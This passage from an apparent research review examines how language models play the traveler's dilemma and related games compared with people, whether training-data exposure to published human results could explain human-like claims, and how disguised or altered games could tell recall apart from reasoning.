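| Gemma-3-12B | 19% | 70% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2% | 93% | 13% |

The prompt still promised a 99% chance of another round, so the first column isn't a true one-shot result. But it shows how much models can differ in the same game. Llama-3.3-70B nearly always made the highest claim and GPT-OSS-120B almost never did, so a study that tested only one model would reach a conclusion about language models that depended on which one it chose.

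Averages from repeated play can also hide large differences between runs. With 40 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across its three runs was 47 percentage points. Cooperation stayed high in some runs and fell sharply in others. With this much variation, a modest penalty effect would be very hard to detect.

Training a model on another game can change its claims more than changing the penalty did in any of these studies. Researchers trained Mistral-7B on written reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperating in a public goods game. This raised its cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma from 17% to 96% when 80 rounds were visible.

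### Which penalties the studies cover

The relative penalty makes it easier to see where the model studies overlap with the human ones:

| Study | Players | Allowed claims | Penalty | Relative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | models, choosing 99 or 100 | 2–100 and 20–100 | 2 and 20 | 2% and 25% |
| *COOPSHIFT*, 64 claims | models, repeated play | 2–65 | 2.6 to 13.6 | 4% to 22% |
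| *COOPSHIFT*, 8 claims | models, repeated play | 2–9 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 17% to 34% |
| *CoopEval* | models, one-shot | 2–5 | 2 | 67% |
| Virginia (1999) | people, ten rounds | 80–200 | 5 to 80 | 4% to 67% |
| Umbhauer | people, one-shot | 2–100 | 5 and 35 | 5% and 36% |
| Goeree and Holt | people, one-shot | 180–300 | 5 and 180 | 4% and 150% |

*COOPSHIFT* covers the range of penalties over which people's claims fall from near the top to around the middle. It doesn't test the larger penalties at which people's claims came close to the equilibrium, so it can't show whether its models' claims would eventually fall that far too. Its published averages also combine games with different numbers of possible claims, so the average at each value of τ mixes fairly different relative penalties.

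Comparing *COOPSHIFT* with *CoopEval* doesn't establish that newer models lower their claims when the penalty rises. The post-trained models in *COOPSHIFT* claimed around 60 to 67 on the 100-point scale at relative penalties of roughly 9% to 26%, while the newer models in *CoopEval* claimed close to the minimum at 67%. Together, these results resemble the human penalty effect, but the *CoopEval* models were also more capable, played only once and could make only four different claims. Any of these differences could have lowered their claims. Only *COOPSHIFT* varied the penalty, and claims barely changed when it did.

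None of these papers measures how a frontier model's claims change across several penalties. A useful first test would be to have current models play, many times, each of the two games that Umbhauer's students played.

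## What has been written about the game, and what would a model recalling it do?

If a current model's claims fell as steeply as those of the Strasbourg students, it might still be because its training text describes how people play. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises this problem for simulations that use language models in place of people, since a model trained on the scientific literature may just reproduce what researchers have found. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers who compare models with people rarely check whether their experimental materials overlap with the training data. Some overlap is very likely for the traveler's dilemma, because the game has been popular with teachers and science writers for decades.

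### Texts that describe the game

The game's online encyclopedia article covers nearly everything a model would be asked in a test. It contains Basu's story, a payoff table and two derivations of the answer 2, one by repeated undercutting and one by elimination. It also reports that the equilibrium predicted people's claims badly when the penalty was small and rather well when it was large. The same wording appears elsewhere, for example on a page of personal notes hosted on GitHub.

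Basu's Scientific American article gives the Virginia students' average claims at the lowest and highest penalties. Science News's *Traveler's Dilemma: When it's smart to be dumb* also reports these results and offers a model by David Wolpert and colleagues as an explanation. In the model, the best claim against an opponent who chooses at random starts at 97 or 98 and falls to 2 as the penalty grows.

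The most detailed text is a chapter in a draft of the textbook *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* (Holt, 2005). Holt, one of the Virginia experimenters, plots the students' average claims round by round at four penalties, then shows readers how to reproduce the pattern in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet starts with the belief that the other player will claim 80, calculates noisy replies to it, and uses those replies as the next belief. At a penalty of 10, the average claim rises to 133, then 166, and settles at 178, close to what the students claimed. At a penalty of 50, it settles near the minimum. An appendix includes instructions for playing the game in class, so a researcher's prompt may resemble text that a model has already seen. The bookseller Powell's also lists a chapter on the game in the published textbook.

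Course material often concentrates on the derivation. A Duke University handout has students play the game and then find and prove the equilibrium, and Martin Schuster (2023), on a German teaching site, works through it by backward induction. Some popular accounts mention that people claim high but leave out the effect of the penalty:

| Text | Equilibrium claim | High human claims | Penalty effect |
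|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | yes | yes | yes |
| Basu's Scientific American article | yes | yes | yes, with averages |
| Science News | yes | yes | yes |
| Holt | yes | yes | yes, with averages by round |
| Vecon Lab | yes | yes | yes |
| Roberts and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Scientific American's *Sensible Irrationality* | yes | yes | no |
| Futility Closet | yes | as a guess | no |

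The table includes the paper by Roberts and colleagues because it restates the human results before reporting its tests of language models. The training data for models trained after April 2024 may therefore include both the human penalty effect and a report that language models show it too.

Not every text says that rational players must claim 2. In a letter in Scientific American's *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory*, the game theorist Adam Brandenburger argues that rationality alone doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium, which requires much stricter conditions. In his view, high claims conflict with the equilibrium but not with game theory as a whole.

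### The theorem and the experiment

A model could recall two different things about the traveler's dilemma: the theorem that the lowest claim is the only equilibrium, and the experiment in which people made high claims when the penalty was small and low claims when it was large.

A model that recalled the theorem would make the lowest claim at every penalty, which is the textbook rational choice. A model that worked through the elimination argument would do the same, so those claims wouldn't show whether the model had reasoned or recalled the answer.

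A model that recalled the experiment would show a human-like penalty effect without reasoning about what the other player might do. It would only need to detect whether the penalty was large or small and adjust its claim to match the published result. This is the more worrying possibility for anyone using the penalty effect to test reasoning, because the human-like answer is in the training text.

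How far the claims would fall depends on which text the model recalled. Basu's average of 120 at the high penalty corresponds to a claim of about 35 when claims run from 2 to 100. The encyclopedia article and Vecon Lab describe play at high penalties as close to the equilibrium, or a claim of about 2. A model that recalled only the shorter popular accounts might claim in the 90s at every penalty, because those accounts report only that people claim high.

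Most of these texts describe only the two extremes, so they give little guidance for penalties in between. A model that relied on them might jump from high claims to low ones at some point, while a model that calculated payoffs should lower its claims more gradually. Testing ten penalties instead of two would help show which the model was doing, though Holt's chart includes some intermediate results.

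### What each process predicts

At least three explanations other than recall could account for a human-like response to the penalty. One is payoff comparison, which explained the results of Roberts and colleagues without any strategic reasoning. A model may also have learned general habits from human writing, such as asking for less when the penalty for greed is large, without recalling anything about this game. Or it may form beliefs about what the other player will do and choose the best reply to those beliefs.

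The table below gives rough predictions for a one-shot game in which the model can name any claim from 2 to 100. The small penalty is 5 and the large one is 35, as in Strasbourg. The disguised game keeps these payoffs but replaces the travelers and their luggage with another story. The altered game keeps the travelers but gives the bonus to the higher claimant and the penalty to the lower one. In that game, claiming 100 pays at least as much as any other claim, whatever the opponent does.

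The best reply in the table is for a player who considers all of the opponent's claims equally likely. Cells in the same column that share a letter are too similar to tell apart from a modest number of answers.

| Process | Small penalty | Large penalty | Disguised game, both penalties | Altered game, large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled theorem | 2 | 2 **(B)** | no stored answer **(D)** | 2 **(F)** |
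| Recalled experiment | 80 to 100 **(A)** | 2 to 35 **(B, C)** | no stored answer **(D)** | 2 to 35 **(F)** |
| Payoff comparison | 99 **(A)** | 99 | 99 at both | 100 **(G)** |
| Habits from human writing | high, often 100 **(A)** | lower, widely spread **(C)** | falls as the penalty rises **(E)** | probably close to 100 **(G)** |
| Best reply to beliefs | 90 or 91 **(A)** | 30 or 31 **(C)** | falls as the penalty rises **(E)** | 100 **(G)** |

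When the penalty is small, four of the five processes predict a high claim. A claim of 97 in Basu's original game would therefore rule out little except that the model is recalling the theorem.

Simple payoff comparison produces a penalty effect in the two-claim experiment by Roberts and colleagues, but not when any claim is allowed. The largest possible payment is then 99 + R, for claiming 99 against 100, so 99 is the most attractive claim at both penalties. This holds only if the model compares the best payment for each claim. If the prompt contains a full payoff table and the model averages across each row, it will choose exactly as a player who expects random play would.

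The disguised game separates recall of the experiment from general habits only if the model doesn't recognize the game. A capable model might identify the traveler's dilemma from the payoffs alone, and it could then use either kind of recall again. Researchers can check by asking the model afterward which game it was playing.

The altered game best separates recall from reasoning when the penalty is large. When the penalty is small, a model that recalled the experiment and a model that understood the new rules would both make high claims.

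None of the four conditions shows whether a model is following general habits or choosing a best reply to the claim it expects. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its opponent, for example by showing it past claims that were mostly around 40. A model choosing a best reply should then claim close to 40 or below, even when the penalty is small.

Most of the model results so far come from cases where the table is least useful for telling recall from reasoning. In the game with four options and a penalty of 2, models made low claims, but recalling the theorem, recalling the experiment or choosing the best reply to random play would all lead to low claims. The flat averages of 60 to 67 in *COOPSHIFT* fit neither kind of recall, although that study used repeated play, which most of the texts above cover only briefly.

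### Searching the training data

The most direct way to check for exposure is to search the training data, but few developers publish it. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 2's sources, which include web pages, Wikipedia and academic papers. The game appears in all three kinds of text. A researcher could use infini-gram, a tool that can find any string of words in a corpus of this size, to search for "traveler's dilemma" and read the surrounding passages.

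The search has to cover the whole corpus. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched OLMo 2's training data for problems from a well-known set of mathematics questions, using 15 consecutive words from the middle of each problem where it was long enough. The search found matches for 53% of these problems in the full corpus but only 8% in the general web portion.

Exact searches also miss text that makes the same point in other words. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that rephrased questions can often get past filters that look for shared runs of words. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every exact copy from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The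 new model could still complete about 40% of them, often because near-copies remained. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches cut this to about 1%. The game's story and proof exist in dozens of slightly different versions, so finding no exact match would be very weak evidence that a model had not been trained on them.

### Testing the model itself

When the training data is secret, researchers can give a model the start of a passage and see whether it produces the rest. Anand tested how well this works on seven openly available models. As a control, he used competition problems from 2025 and 2026, including 30 from 2026 that were newer than any of the models.

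Given the first 80% of a problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly 8.6% of the time on the control problems, and 6.2% of the time on the 2026 set alone. Many of these problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can produce even if the problem was not in its training data. Given 60% or less, the models never reproduced the rest of a control problem exactly. A test on the traveler's dilemma should therefore hide a long and distinctive stretch of text. A model that completes "the only Nash equilibrium is" with "for both players to claim the minimum" may be applying game theory rather than recalling a particular text.

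The test can also miss text that a model saw in training. In earlier research, one version of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, had reproduced 54.6% of the older mathematics problems exactly. A DeepSeek model built by training that version further showed almost no recall specific to those problems. It may have kept some benefit from the exposure while losing the ability to recite the text, although Anand doesn't claim to have proved this. Since assistants such as ChatGPT have all had extensive post-training, a failure to recite Basu's article wouldn't show that the article was missing from their training data.

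Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to a text, on the theory that these should be higher for text in its training data. Shi and colleagues compared 18 such methods on matched passages, some from OLMo 2's training data and some not. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training passage above a randomly chosen outside one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best methods averaged 0.68. Among methods that needed no labeled examples, the best reached only 0.59 on ordinary pre-training text, where most descriptions of the game would be.

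Tests for whether a model was trained on a whole collection of text are also unreliable. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran 335 evaluations of methods for detecting whether a model had been exposed to test questions, and only 201 gave the correct result. They conclude that statistical detection can't yet replace knowing what the developer trained on.

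Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show why a negative result is hard to interpret. For an 80% chance of detecting exposure, with a 5% false-alarm rate, their approximation for the number of passages needed is

m ≈ (2.49 / (α · e))²

where α is the share of passages the model has seen and e is how far apart the test's average scores for seen and unseen passages are, in standard deviations. If the model has seen all of the passages and e is 0.5, the test needs about 25. If it has seen half of them, the test needs about 99. These have to be independent, so the encyclopedia article and the notes page that copies it would count once. Even these numbers are optimistic as a guide, because the formula misjudged the required sample in all nine of the settings that passed the study's validity checks. The signal was also weaker for paraphrases than for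 exact copies.

### Asking which experiment it is

A simpler approach is to show the model the instructions and ask where they come from. *Machine Spirits* (2026) did this with a laboratory experiment on price bubbles, asking each model five times. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all correctly named the original paper and its authors.

This is strong evidence of exposure, since a model is unlikely to produce a title and a list of authors by chance. It is much weaker evidence about how the models made their decisions. A keyword search of the justifications they gave while playing found that o3 mentioned one of the original researchers and "previous experiments". Gemini used two of the search phrases, fewer than 11 times each in 1,800 justifications, and no other model used any. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 could identify the experiment but never mentioned it when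 explaining their choices. Recall may have influenced those choices without appearing in the explanations, or it may have had no influence.

### Comparing material from before and after training

A model can't recall something published after its training data was collected. If it does much better on older questions than on newer ones of the same kind, a likely reason is that it saw the older ones in training.

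Results from this method vary. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose sources appeared after their training cutoff as on earlier ones, though the newest model had only three such questions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found signs of exposure in two Gemini models, which gave more extreme probabilities for events before their cutoffs. Restricting the test to 94 clean questions also changed the ranking of models considerably, with Claude Opus falling from second to ninth.

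The form of a question can affect a model's score more than the question's age. *Test of Time* (2025) had a language model write questions from scientific papers and found no drop in performance after the cutoff. A drop appeared when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. Rephrasing questions from an existing coding test removed a drop that others had reported. A model may therefore have seen the older material even if its scores are equal before and after the cutoff.

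Basu's game dates from 1994, so every language model postdates it, but some of the results on how people play it are recent enough to help test for recall. Capra, Holt and Lin collected their data on the order of moves in late 2025, so a model trained before then can't have learned from their paper that first movers claim less. If such a model also claimed less when moving first, it couldn't be recalling the published finding.

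### Why exposure doesn't settle the question

Proof that a model had trained on Basu's article wouldn't explain a claim of 2, 95 or 35, because the article contains support for all three. Basu derives 2, writes that he would himself play a large number, "perhaps 95", and reports an average at the high penalty equivalent to about 35. Training on the article makes recall possible, but it doesn't determine which part the model will recall, if any.

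Experiments that control the training data also show that exposure doesn't always affect a model's answers. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that a model whose training data included five copies of a test didn't score consistently higher than an identical model that hadn't seen the test. After both models went through post-training, a gap of more than two percentage points appeared in nearly every case. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares two matched training runs, one with test material in the data and one without. Including the material substantially raised scores on some tests, but scores on one set of coding problems stayed close to zero either way.

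Rubinstein had the same difficulty with human players. He suggested that people in his survey who claimed 180, the equilibrium, might have worked it out or might already have known the game. He had some evidence about the other claims from response times. People who claimed 295 to 299 took 96 seconds on average, compared with about 70 for those who claimed 300 or anything from 181 to 294. That fits his idea that the slower group was reasoning strategically, but it doesn't show whether the players who chose 180 worked out the answer or already knew it.

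The cleanest test would be to train a language model twice, once with every text about the traveler's dilemma and once without them, and compare how the penalty affects each version's answers. Researchers could do this with a small open model but not with a closed one such as GPT-5.2, where they have to change the game instead and see whether the answer changes.

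## What happens when a familiar game is disguised or altered?

A disguised game keeps the payoffs but changes the story and labels, so the wording no longer points to a published answer. An altered game keeps the familiar story but changes the rules or payoffs, so the published answer is wrong.

A model might lower its claim when the penalty rises in Basu's version of the game. If it also does so in a disguised version, the effect doesn't depend on the story about the airline and the luggage, but the model may still have recognized the payoffs or followed a general habit. If the effect disappears, the model may have been recalling the human results, or the new story may have confused it or triggered different habits.

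An altered game can give clearer evidence of recall. A model that still gives the old answer is probably recalling it, as long as it understood the new rules. A model that gives the new answer has probably used the payoffs in the prompt, but it may not have considered the other player, because some alterations make one option best whatever that player does.

### A prisoner's dilemma about air conditioning

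Roberts and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma in the same study that tested the traveler's dilemma. They thought the original was probably well represented in training text, and they wanted to avoid the usual moral preference for cooperating in it. So they replaced the prisoners with two roommates who share an air conditioner. For a version with higher stakes, they used two people in space who share a life-support system. The player's outcomes were:

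| Player | Other person | Air conditioner | Life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses it | doesn't | cold | lives 10 years |
| doesn't | doesn't | cool | lives 4 years |
| uses it | uses it | warm | lives 2 years |
| doesn't | uses it | hot | dies tomorrow |

The player wants to be cold in one story and to live as long as possible in the other. The selfish choice is to use the system, and the cooperative choice is to leave it alone.

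With the air conditioner, Solar, Mistral and Llama-2 strongly preferred to cooperate, while Gemma showed no clear preference. With life support, all four partially preferred the selfish choice. Roberts and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi and others, in which people in Japan cooperated less when more money was at stake.

The game was disguised, so the models' cooperation was probably not a response to the words "prisoner's dilemma" or a story about prison. But people write a lot about being considerate to roommates, so the new story may also have encouraged cooperation.

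The effect of the stakes is harder to interpret because the story and the form of the payoffs changed along with them. The air-conditioner prompt describes the payoffs in words and specifies only that the player wants to be cold and doesn't want to be hot or warm, so the model has to work out that warm is better than hot. The life-support prompt gives the payoffs as numbers of years, which makes their order obvious.

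That prompt also attaches death to the cooperative choice. Solar and Mistral now linked the word "worst" more strongly to cooperating, but they didn't link "best" more strongly to either choice. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a person might feel the same way, unwilling either to shorten someone else's life or to trust them. A model that linked "worst" to whichever option mentions dying would produce the same result. A cleaner test would have kept the life-support story and changed only the number of years.

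Their traveler's dilemma was not disguised in this way. The prompts leave out the game's name but keep the airline and the broken souvenirs, so a model that had read about the game could easily have recognized it.

The preprint also reports ratings from the two less stable models. Llama-2 preferred a claim of 99 over one of 100 at both penalties. Gemma preferred 99 at the low penalty and became indifferent at the high one, the opposite of Solar and Mistral. Llama-2 shifted in the disguised prisoner's dilemma but not in the undisguised traveler's dilemma, a difference that is hard to explain by recall of human results alone.

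*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a lighter disguise. Its prompts call the two choices blue and yellow and never name the game. But they keep a standard set of payoffs, so a capable model might still recognize the game.

### Raising the stakes without changing the story

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024), in *Homo-Silicus*, ran Yamagishi's experiment on three models with the same story at every stake. Each player receives 100, 200 or 400 yen and either keeps it or sends it to the other player, who then gets double. The researchers queried each model as 400 simulated students. The shares that cooperated by sending the money were:

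| Stake | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 53% | 8% | 57% |
| 200 yen | 60% | 9% | 60% |
| 400 yen | 64% | 7% | 65% |

Yamagishi's students cooperated less as the stake grew. Two of the models cooperated slightly more, and GPT-4 hardly changed.

Even the small increases may not be a response to the stakes. Each simulated student played all three games in one conversation, and all three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whatever the amounts. Polachek and colleagues used four orders, in which the 100-yen game always came first or last and the 400-yen game came second in two. If cooperation fell more between the second and third games than between the first and second, average cooperation would be higher at 400 yen even if the stakes had no effect.

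When the prompt called the choices Strategy A and Strategy B, GPT-4's cooperation fell to zero at every stake, a larger effect than that of quadrupling the stakes. In a test of the traveler's dilemma, researchers should run each penalty in a separate conversation, and they should try more than one wording before attributing a change in claims to the penalty.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), the same researchers later tested ten models on two games about dividing money. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share to another, who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In the dictator game, the second player has to accept. The design followed an experiment in northeast India, where people offered a smaller share in the ultimatum game as the sum rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added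 a stake of 200,000 rupees for the models. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered the share it offered as the stakes grew, and it offered much less than people did.

The comparison between the two games is more useful here because one is an altered version of the other. The prompts are almost the same, but in the dictator game the second player can't reject the offer, so a player who cares about money should offer no more than before. Five of the models did offer less: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and, except at the highest stake, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, offered more.

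Giving away more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game is evidence against careful strategic reasoning, but giving away less isn't strong evidence for it. Both games are famous, so a model could recall a separate answer for each. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator and most often offered one rupee in the ultimatum game, which is close to the textbook answers. Its written reasoning also addressed how little it could offer without being rejected.

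### A less famous game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose the 11–20 game because models were less likely to have memorized it. Each player receives the amount they request, plus a bonus if they request exactly one shekel less than the other player. Between February and April 2024, the researchers gave the instructions to eight models, in 1,000 separate sessions per model.

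In the original human experiment, the typical request was 17, three steps of undercutting from 20. Most of the models asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and its requests spanned the whole range.

Gao and colleagues also ran two altered versions that already had human results:

- **Cycle version.** A player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People chose 19 more often and undercut by fewer steps overall. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their requests, while GPT-3.5 moved toward 12.
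- **Costless version.** Every request from 11 to 19 gives up the same amount compared with 20, so undercutting further costs nothing extra. People's requests didn't change significantly, and neither did those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

A model that doesn't change its request therefore differs from people in the cycle version but resembles them in the costless one. However, the costless version casts doubt on GPT-4's explanation that it requested 19 because of loss aversion, since it still didn't go lower when doing so no longer risked a larger loss.

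To check for memorization, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions for the 11–20 game and for the better-known beauty contest, in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. The models reproduced the beauty contest instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time, but the best model reproduced the 11–20 instructions correctly only 2.9% of the time. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, so the researchers suspect that memorization helped there. The contrast fits that explanation, but the two games also differ in their rules, and a model can know a game's results without being able to recite its instructions.

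They then gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the original paper to consult, and both models' requests moved closer to people's. After they trained GPT-4o on the participants' published choices and reasons, they no longer found a statistically significant difference between its requests and the human ones. This shows that access to published results can make a model's choices look human. None of these models is current, so the results are weak evidence of how a newer model would play.

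In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) varied the same game's allowed requests, bonus and other rules to define 883,320 games, then had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500. Hardly any of these games could have been in a model's training data. The researchers had already built a set of GPT-4o agents with prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning, in proportions that matched the original human experiment. In the average new game, these agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without such prompts.

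So GPT-4o could apply a way of reasoning to games it had almost certainly never seen, but the researchers' prompts supplied that reasoning, and the model predicted people's choices less well without it. Manning and Horton also tried prompts with no basis in theory, such as personality types and historical figures. Some of these prompts produced choices that matched people's in one version of the game but not in others. A model that matches people in Basu's game alone could likewise fail to match them in other versions.

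Other tests can now use the human data from these altered games. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), for example, uses 4,172 choices from 1,480 of the designs. The human experiments on the traveler's dilemma cover far fewer combinations of range and penalty.

### A gamble that stops after 20 tosses

The St. Petersburg game has only one player, but it raises the same problem as the traveler's dilemma, because human behavior differs greatly from the theory and both are well known. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 dollars if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 dollars on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 1 dollar to the expected payment, which makes it infinite. Yet people will pay only a small amount to play.

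Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for the most they would pay. Most gave human-looking answers. With moderate randomness in the models' output, 26 gave a finite bid, and the median bid was $10.

The researchers then changed the game in four ways. They compared each model's answers with the pattern they expected from people and with the amount that the arithmetic suggested:

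| Change | Expected from people | Suggested by arithmetic | Models that followed the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | less than 21 dollars | 21 dollars | 26 of 28 |
| 100 plays, with 10,000 dollars to spend | more than for one play, but less than 100 dollars each | 100 dollars each | 13 of 28 |
| Player has 100 or 10,000 dollars | somewhat more when richer | nearly all the money | 13 of 28 |
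| Player has a low-, middle- or high-paid job | somewhat more when better paid | an extreme amount | 0 of 28 |

Only five models adjusted to the player's wealth in the way people were expected to, and only six adjusted to the player's job. Most of the others responded to the job weakly or inconsistently.

The 20-toss version is the most revealing because at least 11 models must have bid about 21 dollars for it but 10 dollars or less for the unlimited game, which is worth more. No sensible attitude to risk would produce that pair of bids. More likely, the models calculated the expected value when it was finite and fell back on a familiar-looking small number when it was infinite.

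With randomness turned off, telling the models to imagine being human raised the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27, out of 112 combinations of model and change.

Huang and colleagues didn't run the altered games on people and instead took their idea of a human-like response from earlier research on risk. Their study is therefore stronger evidence of inconsistency in the models than of a difference between models and people. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning in most cases, and a model that reasoned at length might have noticed that it was paying more for less.

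A model could be similarly inconsistent in the traveler's dilemma. It might claim 97 in Basu's version because that looks like a typical human answer, then calculate its claim by a different method when the range and penalty are unfamiliar. Testing it on several unusual ranges would show whether one method could explain all its claims.

### New payoffs in small matrix games

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3.5-9B was perfect on textbook games but did far worse on unfamiliar ones. They asked it for equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games with random payoffs, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Even when the researchers counted only the best of four attempts, the model came close enough to equilibrium in 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and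 2% with five.

This supports recall as an explanation for the textbook results, but the random tables were also new games, and many probably required players to choose randomly among their options with exact probabilities. Presenting the textbook games without their names would have separated familiarity from difficulty more cleanly.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation, however. Simply choosing the single option with the best worst case succeeded in 72% of the two-option games. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success rate to 10%. After Nie and colleagues trained it on solved games with two or three options, it succeeded in 61% of the five-option games. A small model can therefore learn to approximate the calculation, even if it doesn't do so by default.

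*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models reason in games. In its tournaments, models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against different opponents and with different chances of another round. Their play changed with both, each model had its own style, and their written explanations referred to patterns in the opponent's moves. The study argues that there were too many possible situations for memorized moves to cover. This is a good argument against recall of exact moves, but the models' training data also included a lot of research on the repeated game, and they could have applied its general advice, such as to cooperate less when the game may end soon.

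The closest parallel to the penalty effect is a version of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt included in the same 2001 paper as their traveler's dilemma. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six recent models a disguised version with neutral letters and no game name. With the original labels and one of the study's sets of prizes, the first player's payments in dollars are:

| First player | Second player chooses Left | Second player chooses Right |
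|---|---|---|
| Top | 80 | 10 |
| Bottom | 10 | 20 |

The second player gets 20 dollars when the choices don't match and 10 when they do. In equilibrium, the first player has to choose Top exactly half the time, because otherwise the second player could exploit the pattern. This stays true if the first player's 80-dollar prize changes to 20 or 40. As with the penalty, theory predicts that the first player won't respond to a payoff that looks important.

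People respond to the size of the prize. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96% chose Top when the prize was large. When Foster let the models reason before answering, they chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time, so a human-like effect can persist when the game is disguised.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they came to prefer Top in an unusual way. Foster read a sample of replies, including 16 from Gemma 4 and 12 from Qwen3.8. All 28 of these worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then gave a reason for choosing one option instead of mixing. When he offered the models a random number generator, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it in most games, and their preference for Top almost disappeared. If they had chosen Top only because 80 dollars looked attractive, the generator should have made less difference.

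A player doesn't have to randomize in the traveler's dilemma, so this explanation doesn't apply there. But a disguised version could also reproduce the effect seen in humans and leave its cause unclear.

### Rewarding the higher claim

Human data already exist for an altered traveler's dilemma. *Truth, Honesty, and Strategic Interactions* (Bernabe, Hossain and Yu, 2021) keeps the airline and the damaged souvenirs but reverses the incentive. Players claim from 20 to 100. The higher claimant receives their own claim plus 5, and the lower claimant receives their own claim minus a penalty of 5. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount.

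Claiming 100 is now best whatever the other player does. It pays 105 against any lower claim and 100 against another 100. A claim of 99 pays at most 104, and only 94 against a claim of 100. The only equilibrium is for both players to claim 100, and players can find it without assuming anything about each other's rationality.

In early 2020, the researchers had 213 people in Toronto play this game and 212 play the ordinary one. In the first round, no one knew the souvenir's price:

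| | Ordinary game | Higher claim rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium claim | 20 | 100 |
| Average claim | 60.6 | 86.5 |
| Share making the equilibrium claim | about 8.5% | 61% |

The ordinary average is lower than in most other experiments with such a small penalty. Bernabe and colleagues suspect that people were guessing at a price, because the instructions said some later rounds would give one.

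In those later rounds, the price was 25, 40, 60, 75 or 95. It had no effect on the payoffs, but many people who had claimed 100 lowered their claims toward it. At every price except 95, only 30% to 40% still claimed 100. Since a claim of 100 always pays more, the researchers attribute much of this to a preference for honesty. A model that claimed 100 at every price would maximize its payment but behave unlike most of the people in the experiment.

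A test of recall needs to vary the penalty. In the altered game, a larger penalty strengthens the case for claiming the maximum. If the other player is equally likely to make any claim from 20 to 100, a claim of 100 earns about 45 more on average than a claim of 60 when the penalty is 5, and about 60 more when it is 20. A player who works from the payoffs therefore has no reason to claim less as the penalty rises, so a model that did would be showing the penalty effect from the familiar game.

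The Virginia experiment's range of 80 to 200 and penalties of 5 and 80 would suit this test. The numbers would strengthen the cue for recall, and no payment could be negative. The predicted claims are:

| Process | 20–100, penalty 5 | 80–200, penalty 5 | 80–200, penalty 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the theorem | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Recalling the human experiment | about 87 | about 180 | 80 to 120 |
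| Choosing the largest stated payment | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Working out the best claim | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The figure of 87 comes from putting the Virginia students' low-penalty average at the same point in the smaller range. It is very close to the 86.5 that people averaged in the altered game, so at a penalty of 5 a model could match the human average by recalling results from the wrong game. The spread of claims would help reveal this, since most people claimed exactly 100, but the large penalty would be a much clearer test.

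The last two rows are identical, so this game can reveal recall but can't show that a model has reasoned about the other player. Testing for such reasoning also requires the ordinary game, where the best claim depends on what the other player does.

A low claim could also come from misreading the rules. Bernabe and colleagues asked their participants to calculate three payments before they played, and 77.5% got all three right in the altered game. Researchers could ask a model similar questions in a separate conversation. They could also present the altered game with a different story. If a model claimed 200 in that version but 80 when the same game was about an airline and souvenirs, the familiar story would probably be the cause of the lower claim.

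## Does matching human choices show human-like reasoning?

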